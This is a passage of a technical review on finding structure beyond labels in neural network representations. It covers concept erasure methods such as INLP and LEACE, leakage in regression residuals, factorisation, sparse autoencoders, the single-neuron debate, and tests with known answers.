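Researchers who want to stop a model from using a person's gender or race have developed a parallel set of methods called "concept erasure". Most of these methods need labels only to fit a transformation, which can then be applied to any vector, whereas regression needs labels for every input whose residual it computes.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then removes the direction the classifier uses by projecting every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that do not affect its output. One projection is rarely enough because several directions may each partly capture the attribute, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction, and repeats until classifiers do no better than chance.

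Each round of INLP also deletes any other information carried by the direction it removes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection for removing gender from word vectors. The projection removes the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a standard test of bias in word associations.

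LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", makes the smallest change that does the job. Belrose and colleagues derived it in *LEACE* (2023). For a vector *x*, it computes

*r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)*

Here *μ* is the mean of the vectors, *Σ* is their covariance matrix, and *Σ_xy* holds the covariances between the vectors' entries and the labels. *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of *Σ*^−½*Σ_xy*. Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector, whitens it with *Σ*^−½, uses *P* to pick out the part that lies along directions correlated with the labels, undoes the whitening with *Σ*^½, and subtracts the result from the original vector.

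LEACE guarantees that, after it transforms a representation, no linear predictor of the labels does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. The transformation gives the groups defined by a label the same mean vector, so any linear score has the same average in each group. With a convex loss, replacing the scores within a group by their average never increases the expected loss. Doing this in every group turns the predictor into a constant, so the original predictor cannot have been better than the best constant. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to fit LEACE and approximately for new data.

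The regression residual satisfies the same condition. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* proves that, among all representations uncorrelated with the labels, the residual (with the mean added back) is the closest to the original. It can be closer than the output of ordinary LEACE because computing it uses each input's label. The table shows what the methods leave of the eight items when color and shape are the labels and glossiness is again independent of both. The last column gives the mean squared change to the vectors, whose total variance is 8.

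| Method | What remains | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Regression residual | *c* and *ab*+*c* | 5 |
| LEACE | *ab*+*c* | 5.5 |
| One mean projection per label | *ab*+*c* | 6 |
| INLP | nothing | 8 |

The second number in the representation is *b*+*c*. Regression uses the value of *b* for each item, so it can subtract *b* and keep *c*. LEACE is given only the sum, so removing shape also removes the clearest trace of glossiness. INLP removes everything. Its first classifier for shape uses the second number minus half the third. The direction that remains still correlates with shape, so the next round removes that too.

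LEACE also removes up to one direction for every label. This suits a search for bias, which may involve only one or two labels, but not a search for structure beyond a long list of labels. With 2,343 labels and 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 vector, LEACE could map every photograph's vector to the same point. In the example, adding *ab* as a third label makes LEACE remove everything, while the regression residual still contains pure glossiness. For large label sets, regression is the only one of these methods that leaves much to examine.

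### How known labels survive

Two groups of vectors can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. For example, if the vectors of red items cluster near the centre and those of blue items form a ring around it, both means are at the centre. No linear probe can separate the groups, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly.

The traces that an erased attribute leaves can be large. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four vision networks, using attributes from CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. They measured how often a probe gave a photograph with the erased attribute a higher score than one without it, where chance is 0.5. Linear probes reached exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, while small nonlinear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. For practical purposes, the attribute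 was still present in a form that linear probes could barely detect.

A label can also survive among inputs that share some other property. In the worked example, the residual reveals *c* and *ab*, which together carry no information about shape, so no probe can recover shape from it across all eight items. Among the red items alone, however, *ab* equals *b*, and the third number minus the second always gives the shape.

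He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when attributes are correlated. Suppose shape and glossiness are correlated, and shape has been erased so that it is linearly unreadable over all items. If glossy and matte items still have different mean vectors, shape must be linearly readable among the glossy items, the matte items, or both. This leakage can be avoided only by losing the linear signal for glossiness as well.

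Their medical data show how much of that signal erasure can remove. In 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase the tube from the vectors of a network trained on chest X-rays. A linear probe's score for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73, while a small nonlinear network's fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. If nobody had labelled collapsed lungs, a search for linear dimensions would have had a much weaker signal, although the vectors still contained nearly all the information. Erasing the tube separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, a variant they also offer, restores the linear score to 0.87. But this variant requires labels for collapsed lungs, so it can't be used to discover them.

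Another problem with regression is that it can add information about the label to the residual, because the quantity it subtracts depends on the label. LEACE cannot do this, because it computes its output from the vector alone. In the table of eight items, the matte red square and the glossy red circle have the same representation, (2, 0, 0), but their residuals differ because regression subtracted a different shape term from each.

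For example, if a network represents only glossiness, as a single number, the correlation of 0.6 means that this number predicts shape with 80% accuracy. After regression on shape, the residual is +0.4 for glossy squares, +1.6 for glossy circles, −0.4 for matte circles and −1.6 for matte squares. The residual is uncorrelated with shape, but anyone who knows these four values can use it to identify the shape with 100% accuracy.

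In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on such residuals often extracted the erased concept better than networks trained on the original data. On the X-rays, He and colleagues tested a published method that subtracts the part of each vector predicted by the protected attribute. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear probe for the chest tube scored 0.07 to 0.14 higher on the resulting vectors than on the original ones.

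*Confound-leakage* describes the same effect in medical statistics, where researchers routinely regress age or sex out of their measurements before training a model. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a possible instance. Its predictions of test scores were slightly better after the researchers removed sex, age and education. They had expected the removal to make predictions worse, and concluded that it had leaked information about those variables into the predictions. The difference was small, so this is weak evidence by itself. *Confound-leakage* uses a control that also works for representations. The researchers shuffled the measurements across people, so that they contained no real information, and then applied the regression. Any label that a nonlinear model recovers from the result must have come from the subtraction.

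### Nonlinear erasure and its costs

An older approach tries to remove the nonlinear traces as well by mapping the vectors into a much larger space of nonlinear features and applying linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this blocks only probes that are linear in that larger space, so a probe that is nonlinear in the new features can still succeed.

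Obliviator, a method from Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small networks, each transforming the previous one's output. The training penalises statistical dependence on the unwanted attribute, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In effect, HSIC adds up the squared covariances between many smooth functions of the vector and of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the two are independent. Other terms in the training objective reward keeping the original content. The method works in small steps because removing the attribute conflicts with keeping the content, and a single optimisation tends to end in a poor compromise. Akbari and colleagues report that erasure loses less of the other content in representations from more capable language models, which separate different kinds of information better.

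In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turns the input *x* into an erased vector, and the decoder receives that vector together with the value of the erased concept. The vector therefore does not need to contain the concept, and an HSIC penalty trains the encoder to leave it out. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the concept, the vector keeps as much information about the input as any concept-free representation could.

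This is close to an ideal residual, which would contain everything except the labelled attribute. However, the proof describes a perfect result, which training may not reach. It also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, and that assumption fails in the same cases where regression has problems. If glossiness and shape agree in 80% of items, any representation that encodes glossiness exactly also predicts shape with 80% accuracy, so any method that completely erases shape must also remove some information about glossiness. In simulations by Simai and colleagues, small departures from independence caused only small losses.

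Two earlier papers also describe a conflict between erasing a concept and preserving other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much information about the input can remain once all information about the concept is gone. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that removing a few dimensions already makes a concept much harder to recover, but that strong erasure often requires removing a large subspace. Past a certain point, removing more dimensions makes the concept only slightly harder to recover and considerably damages the remaining information.

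Nonlinear erasure also complicates discovery. The erased vectors are the output of a second network with its own training objective, so a cluster found among them may be a product of that network. Researchers would have to trace the cluster back to the original vectors before attributing it to the model under study.

A search for unlabelled structure may not need complete erasure. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) removed nuisance properties from document vectors using linear methods that need no labels, one of which applies LEACE to K-means clusters instead. Performance on tasks that depend on the documents' meaning improved on average, although probes could still partly recover the nuisance property. On a trilingual Swiss collection, the cluster version matched LEACE with the true labels. On US Supreme Court decisions from three sources, it removed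 less of the nuisance property: a linear probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.62 after LEACE with the true labels. Imperfect removal can evidently be enough to reveal other structure, but separate checks are needed to establish whether that structure is really unlabelled.

### Checks on a residual component

An interaction between labels is the first explanation to check for a component of the residual. The most direct test is to train a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict the component's scores on new inputs from all the labels jointly. In the worked example, a lookup table with the average score for each combination of colour and shape explains 28% of the variance of the leading component and none of the variance of glossiness. With thousands of labels, a failure to predict the component is only weak evidence against an interaction, because most combinations are too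 rare to learn from.

Testing whether the old labels can still be recovered from the residual requires nonlinear probes, trained both on all inputs and within groups that share another label. If the analyst removed the labels by regression, the shuffled control shows how much the subtraction itself contributed. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) does a linear version of the probe test. It studies how individual annotators explain their labels, and removes from each explanation's vector the component along the vector of the text being labelled. It then measures on held-out items how much of the text a regression can still recover. Removing the text made differences between annotators easier to see, though the clusters stayed noisy.

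A residual that still reveals an old label may also contain something new. One can test for this by comparing inputs that share all their labels. Among red squares, for example, colour, shape and any combination of the two are constant, so a component that still separates the squares must reflect something else. This test requires many inputs with identical labels, and it works only if the labels are correct and detailed enough.

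Even a modest rate of label errors can leave much of a labelled attribute in the residual. If 10% of the shape labels are wrong, a somewhat lower rate than Volkov and colleagues found for ImageNet classes, the labels correlate at 0.8 with the true shapes. Regression then removes 64% of the variance due to shape and leaves 36%. The remainder is ±0.2 for correctly labelled items and ±1.8 for mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled items lie at the two ends of the component. Inspecting the most extreme inputs and correcting their labels by hand will usually expose the problem.

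Coarse labels create a subtler false pattern in the residual. Suppose object sizes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and annotators labelled those below zero "small" and those above zero "large". Regressing on these labels subtracts 0.5 from the large objects and adds 0.5 to the small ones, which leaves a quarter of the variance due to size. In the residual, the largest of the "small" objects and the largest objects overall both score close to 0.5. An analyst would see medium-sized objects grouped with the largest ones and might take this for a regularity that people have no word for. The grouping disappears if the regression uses measured size instead of the two labels.

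## Extracting dimensions without using labels

In the worked example with eight items, principal component analysis of the residual returned a blend of glossiness and a colour–shape interaction. Another method would have returned a different direction from the same residual, because a set of vectors does not determine which directions count as its dimensions. Every method uses a rule for choosing them, and the rule affects which properties the method can find.

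### Why a representation has no preferred axes

Let *Z* hold the vectors of *n* inputs as its rows, and let *Q* be a rotation. Replacing *Z* with *ZQ* changes the numbers in the vectors, but the dot products between inputs stay the same:

(*ZQ*)(*ZQ*)ᵀ = *ZQQ*ᵀ*Z*ᵀ = *ZZ*ᵀ

Rotating the representation also leaves distances unchanged, and a linear probe is exactly as accurate as before if its weights are rotated to match. So neither distances nor linear probe accuracy can show that one set of axes is the right one.

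For example, suppose a network represents each photograph by two numbers. The first is 1 if the photograph shows fur and 0 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for water. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the vector for fur, (1, 0), into (0.71, 0.71), and the vector for water, (0, 1), into (−0.71, 0.71). The rotation preserves all the information, but neither number now corresponds to fur or water alone.

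The network's own units provide one set of axes. Many layers end with a function called ReLU, which sets each unit's value to zero if it is negative. Rotating the values before that step would change the network's output, so a unit is not interchangeable with an arbitrary direction. Researchers disagree about whether this makes single units meaningful.

### Variance, parts and sparsity

Principal component analysis chooses axes by variance. After subtracting the mean from every column of *Z*, it looks for *r* directions at right angles, the columns of *V*, that

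minimise ‖*Z* − *ZVV*ᵀ‖²

If half the photographs in the example show only fur and half show only water, the only component contrasts fur with water. If fur, water, both and neither are equally common, all directions have the same variance and the method has no basis for choosing among them. Directions at right angles also cannot separately represent overlapping properties, such as the rating scales that Kozlowski and colleagues measured in word vectors. Rare properties are also easy to miss, because a property present in 1% of photographs has a variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one present in half, and may be lost among the noisy later components.

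Non-negative matrix factorisation describes each input as a sum of parts:

minimise ‖*Z* − *WH*‖², with no negative entries in *W* or *H*

Each row of *H* is a part, and each row of *W* gives the amount of each part in one input. Parts can only add, so they cannot cancel each other out. With the unrotated vectors, this method recovers fur and water even when all four combinations are equally common. But it needs two parts to represent a scale with opposite ends, such as hot and cold. It also cannot exactly reproduce negative numbers, which both the rotated vectors and regression residuals contain.

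Sparse methods look for a description in which few features are active at a time. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which applies the idea to chess networks, gives an objective equivalent to

minimise ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀, with no negative entries in *z*

Here *x* is the network's vector, the columns of *D* are a dictionary of directions, and *z* contains each feature's activation. ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of active features, and *λ* is the penalty for each one. Because a count is hard to optimise, researchers often penalise the sum of the activations, ‖*z*‖₁, instead. The dictionary may contain more directions than *x* has entries, so overlapping properties can each have their own direction. Rare properties add little to the total penalty because their features are seldom active. A property that every input has to some degree, such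 as brightness, adds to the penalty on every input, so the method may split it into several features or represent it poorly.

The sparsity penalty also favours features that combine attributes. Suppose every dictionary direction has length 1. Describing a photograph with both fur and water then takes two features with activations of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature for "fur and water" needs one activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. The method may therefore report a new feature that is just a combination of two labelled attributes, and the feature for fur may no longer respond to every photograph that shows fur.

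### Dimensions from a network's odd-one-out choices

In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) treated VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, like a participant in a psychology experiment. They recorded the 4,096 numbers in its second-to-last layer for each of 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of 1,854 objects in the THINGS database.

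They measured similarity by the dot product of these vectors and used it to derive the network's odd-one-out choices. They randomly sampled 20 million of the collection's approximately 2.3 trillion possible triplets.

They then forgot about the 4,096 numbers and looked for a new, shorter vector *w* for each photograph that would predict the choices. In this model, the probability that photographs *i* and *j* stay together when *k* is the third is

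*p* = exp(*w_i*·*w_j*) / [exp(*w_i*·*w_j*) + exp(*w_i*·*w_k*) + exp(*w_j*·*w_k*)]

Mahner and colleagues extracted the dimensions with a fitting method called VICE, which maximises the probability of the sampled choices while pulling most weights towards zero and allowing no negative weights. Each run started with 150 dimensions and repeatedly dropped those on which too few objects had a weight reliably above zero. They ran the method from 32 random starting points and kept the run whose dimensions recurred most consistently in the other runs.

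The final version had 70 dimensions. The same procedure applied to 4.7 million published human judgements of the 1,854 objects gave 68. The network's dimensions reproduced 84.03% of the variance in the similarities between images. The human dimensions were tested on the 48 objects for which a complete table of human similarities existed. They reproduced 82.85% of the variance, or 91.20% of what any model could explain given how much people's judgements vary. Because the tests differed, the network's 84.03% and the human 82.85% are not directly comparable.

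This method can only find properties that affect which pair in a triplet is closest. It can miss a weak property that rarely changes that choice, even if a probe could decode the property from the vectors.

#### What the 70 dimensions were

Twelve participants labelled the network's dimensions. For each dimension, they saw a grid of 30 images, with the highest-scoring images in the top row, and suggested up to five labels. Some labels described meaning, such as "food-related" and "technology-related". Others described appearance, such as "round", "green" and "stringy". Some dimensions mixed the two, such as one for green, organic things.

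ImageNet has no classes for round or green things, so the dimensions for these properties go beyond the labels VGG-16 was trained on, though anyone can name them. But the "food-related" dimension may be largely a combination of ImageNet classes, since Mahner and colleagues did not subtract the classes' contribution before extracting dimensions. Their procedure would also work on the residuals left after that subtraction, because it needs only the dot products between them.

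Two experts from the laboratory classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from humans or the network. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were predominantly semantic, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also showed a bias towards visual properties, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers.

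Mahner and colleagues tested whether people favoured meaning because the instructions told them to judge the objects. They gave two groups the same 300 triplets, asking one to focus on the object and the other on the whole image. Choices agreed about as well between the groups (0.872) as within the object group (0.874), so the instruction probably made little difference.

#### Generated and altered images

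The 70 dimensions came from choices, so there was no formula for scoring a new image. Mahner and colleagues therefore trained a linear regression to predict each dimension from the 4,096 numbers. The regression explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension and more than 85% in most.

They first used it to produce heatmaps of the image regions that most affected a dimension's score. They then searched for images with extreme scores by sampling 100,000 random images from an image generator, picking the highest-scoring ones and adjusting the generator's input to raise the score further. The search also favored images that scored high only on the chosen dimension. The results generally matched the labels people had given. In a third test, they edited images by turning a white toilet black, making bottles curvier and replacing the background behind a manhole. The scores mostly changed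 as expected from the labels.

The altered images are the best evidence of the three because they change one property and leave most of the picture alone, but there were only a few of them. The generated images show the extreme end of a dimension, which is also where people had looked when choosing the labels.

Comparing the network's dimensions directly with human ones revealed problems that these tests had missed. The best-matching pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but two labels that fitted their dimensions' top images were still partly wrong. The "animal" dimension also gave high scores to cages and mesh, and low scores to some animals. The "string" dimension included other thin, curved things.

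The network's overall similarity table correlated at 0.55 with the human one, and it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the variance the two tables shared. Removing dimensions one at a time from the predictions for 10 million triplets showed that visual and mixed dimensions determined more of the network's choices, while semantic dimensions determined more of people's. In many triplets, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions. The dimensions that raters could not interpret, where any unnamed structure would be, accounted for only 8.0% of the variance in the network's embedding and 3.8% in the human one.

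### Factorising a table of similarities

Turning similarities into choices throws information away. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, skip this step and fit the dimensions to the similarity table *S* directly. Their method, SRF, uses symmetric non-negative factorisation:

*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ, with no negative entries in *W*

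Row *i* of *W* gives the weights of item *i* on *r* dimensions, and the similarity between two items is the sum of the products of their weights on each dimension. For instance, two furry, striped animals are similar partly because of their fur and partly because of their stripes.

This solves the problem with the rotated photographs. Rotation introduces a negative number into the vectors for fur and water, but their dot product stays zero. Two rows without negative entries can have a dot product of zero only if they share no dimension, so the factorisation has to put fur and water on separate dimensions. A photograph with both fur and water gets a weight of 1 on each dimension.

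Non-negativity does not always fix the axes, though. If every photograph had some of both properties, say (2, 1) or (1, 2), rotating all the vectors by up to 26 degrees in either direction would produce no negative numbers, and the fit would be just as good. Consistent with this, in simulations by Mahner, Lam and colleagues, SRF accurately recovered the built-in dimensions when each item had only a few, and did worse as the dimensions overlapped more.

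SRF also needs a table without negative entries. For vectors that contain negative numbers, including residuals, a suitable similarity is exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between two vectors and *σ* is 0.4 times the median distance. This similarity is near zero for all large distances, so the factorisation mostly reflects which items are close together. The fit can leave out missing entries.

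#### Choosing the number of dimensions

The method merges separate properties if it has too few dimensions and fits noise if it has too many. Mahner, Lam and colleagues warn that the extra dimensions may still look meaningful. An analyst searching for unnamed structure could easily mistake one of them for a real property.

A standard remedy is to hide some entries of the table, fit the others, and choose the number of dimensions that best predicts the hidden entries. This can fail because the entries of a similarity table are not independent. Suppose a single dimension produces the whole table, and three items have weights 1, 2 and 3. The similarity between the second and third items is 6. If we hide it, we can still compute it from the others as 2 × 3 / 1, where 2 and 3 are these items' similarities to the first item and 1 is the first item's similarity to itself. With *r* dimensions, *r*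 reference items do the same job:

*S_pq* = *S_pI* *S_II*⁻¹ *S_Iq*

where *I* is the set of reference items. In a noise-free table with 1,854 items and 40 dimensions, a well-chosen 4% of the pairs would determine all the rest. Every model with at least 40 dimensions could then predict the hidden entries perfectly, so the test would not favour 40 over 60.

SRF therefore hides part of the table before cross-validation begins. It keeps only enough pairs in each training set to preserve at least 90% of the strength of the table's stable leading directions. In simulations, this approach identified the true number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. The simulations support the scheme better than the theory does, because SRF keeps a far larger share of pairs on real data (71% for CLIP) than in the idealised case (4%).

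Applied to CLIP's vectors for 1,854 THINGS objects, SRF selected 40 dimensions, including colour and whether something is alive. These dimensions explained 88% of the variance in the similarities between the vectors and recurred reliably across runs from 30 random starts. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used the same kind of factorisation to look for recurring dimensions across 162 models.

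The number of dimensions extracted from human data depends heavily on the method. SRF extracted 35 dimensions from the 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements, roughly half as many as VICE (68) or an earlier published model (66). Yet its 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of new choices, compared with 64.12% for the 66-dimensional model and about 67.7% agreement between people. These data therefore do not establish that human similarity judgements have any particular number of dimensions.

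Separating the dimensions also makes it easier to test for a particular property. RSA compares a property with the whole similarity table, so a major property like "food-related" can make a minor one like "fluffy" hard to detect. In simulations, comparing each property with its best-matching SRF dimension detected minor properties much more often than RSA did. However, Mahner, Lam and colleagues gave SRF the true number of dimensions, which a researcher would not normally know.

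### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds a dictionary of features by training a second network to reproduce the first network's vectors. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common version, which amounts to

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*Ax* + *a*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *d*

The first line computes an activation for every feature, keeps the *K* largest, and sets the others to zero. The second adds up the dictionary directions of the active features to produce *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². If both steps were linear and the dictionary had few directions, the result would be equivalent to principal component analysis. The limit on active features, together with a large dictionary, produces features like "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers".

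Researchers usually name the features automatically. They give a language model texts that strongly activate a feature and texts that don't, and the model proposes a description. One feature described as "Byzantine Empire" responds to English, French and Spanish sentences. A second pass checks how well each description predicts the feature's activations on other texts. This scoring is biased against structure that has no name, since a consistent feature that nobody can describe gets the same low score as a meaningless one.

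Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in tests with concepts chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues review one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's vectors. This is unsurprising because the features are computed from those vectors, so they cannot contain more information about the concept. In another evaluation with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the autoencoder's features.

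They argue that these tests measure the wrong thing. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts. For example, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find which properties of news headlines predict how many readers click on them. The candidates included protest, economic inequality and cats.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if researchers could not have specified it beforehand as the answer to their question, even if they recognise it immediately afterwards. For example, people are familiar with surprise but may not know that it predicts clicks. Success at this task shows that the method can find structure beyond a given label set, but it is not evidence that the method finds concepts people lack.

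*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the approach to images. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of a large vision model, ranks the features by their relevance to a scientific question, and maps where a feature is active in each image. A new discovery can't be checked against known answers, so the evaluation tests whether the procedure can rediscover known traits without being given their names.

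#### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the missing part can matter to the network. A standard test replaces the vectors at one layer of a language model with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, and converting a loss of accuracy into computing power is difficult. But he also warned that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features while raising the prediction error only slightly, which is a problem for any such score. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

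Features may also be incomplete or unstable. In "feature absorption", a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a feature for babies might not activate for babies in bassinets if those have their own feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A feature from a single training run therefore needs further checks before anyone treats it as a property of the original network.

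### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In late 2026, several researchers argued that single neurons had already been good enough for many purposes.

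The dispute mostly concerns the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, which is unrelated to regression residuals. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to this stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do.

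In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He thinks many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron gradually extends its range. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", where "i" and "y" are never adjacent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

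A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this more systematically on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's "experts", blocks of neurons among which a router chooses for each piece of text, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also wrote descriptions of neurons with the help of AI agents. Using only a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description may be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

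Some neurons are easier to understand by what they add than by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that responds to a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and to one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist), adding "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

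The main published challenge concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need for each piece of text to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The paper also shows that the figure from Tigges and colleagues depends on which neurons are counted. They left one always-active expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12%.

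A prediction that needs 286,000 neurons is hard to explain, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. Cammarata's 90% estimate is only about the meaning of individual neurons, so this difficulty does not refute it, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons. If so, anyone studying the residual stream still needs some way of choosing axes, such as a dictionary, even if Cammarata's estimate is right.

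In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks without any extra training, selecting them by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

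Neurons are also convenient for finding structure beyond a label set. Regression on the labels treats each column of *Z* separately, so when the columns are neurons, each column of the residual is the part of one neuron's activity that the labels do not predict. An analyst can rank neurons by this part and look at the inputs where it is largest, without training a second network. This method misses properties spread thinly over many neurons. Such properties are probably common, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A factorisation or a dictionary remains the better tool for finding them.

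## Tests with known answers

Principal component analysis, K-means and factorisation return dimensions or clusters whether or not the data contain any. Researchers can test how far to trust such a method by running it on a problem whose answer they already know. In a positive control, they hide a known distinction and check whether the method recovers it. In a negative control, they run the method on data with nothing to find and record what it returns.

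### Hiding a known distinction

The simplest positive control leaves some labels out of the analysis. For example, an analyst could set aside the 114 material labels from the reverse-probing study, regress out the rest, and check whether a search of the residual separates metal objects from wooden ones. A stricter version also withholds the labels during training, which tests whether the network learns a distinction without being given labels for it.

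If the search does not recover the distinction, either the network never learned it or the search failed to find it. A linear probe trained on the hidden labels helps tell these cases apart. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains the information and the search missed it.

### CIFAR-10 with five labels

Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is a reason to expect the stricter test to fail. When a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making errors on its training images, the vectors in its last layer before the output cluster by label. In the predicted end state, all training images with the same label share a single point, and the points for different labels are equally far apart. The usual mathematical explanation treats every vector as a free variable, so the best arrangement depends only on the labels, not on the images. If this explanation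 were complete, the last layer of a fully trained classifier would contain nothing beyond its training labels.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs (airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, deer with truck) and trained a ResNet-18 on the five resulting labels. The representations collapsed by the usual measures, but two airplane images were still closer together, on average, than an airplane image and a dog image. The ten original classes emerged early in training, before the five labels came to dominate, and were still distinguishable after 1,000 passes through the data.

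To measure how much of the original classes survived, Yang and colleagues reduced each vector to two numbers with t-SNE and used K-means to split each merged class in two. They then trained a linear classifier on the original vectors to predict the ten clusters, and tested it on new images. It assigned more than 93% of them to the right original class, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clusters had no names, so the researchers tried every way of matching them to classes and reported the best result. This gave them little advantage, because a meaningless split of each merged class would have scored only about 50%. They had a bigger advantage in knowing that each merged class had exactly two parts, which someone searching for unknown structure would not know.

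The result depends on the network and its training settings. DenseNet, another common design, also kept the original classes apart, but VGG did not, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why. Some learning rates and penalties on large weights kept the classes apart better than others.

The result also depends on how different the hidden classes are. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 natural groups of five, such as aquatic mammals. After training on the 20 groups, a ResNet-18 separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. A network trained on 20 random groups of the same 100 classes separated them much better. Airplanes and dogs are therefore an easy test. An undiscovered subclass is more likely to resemble its neighbours, as crabs resemble lobsters.

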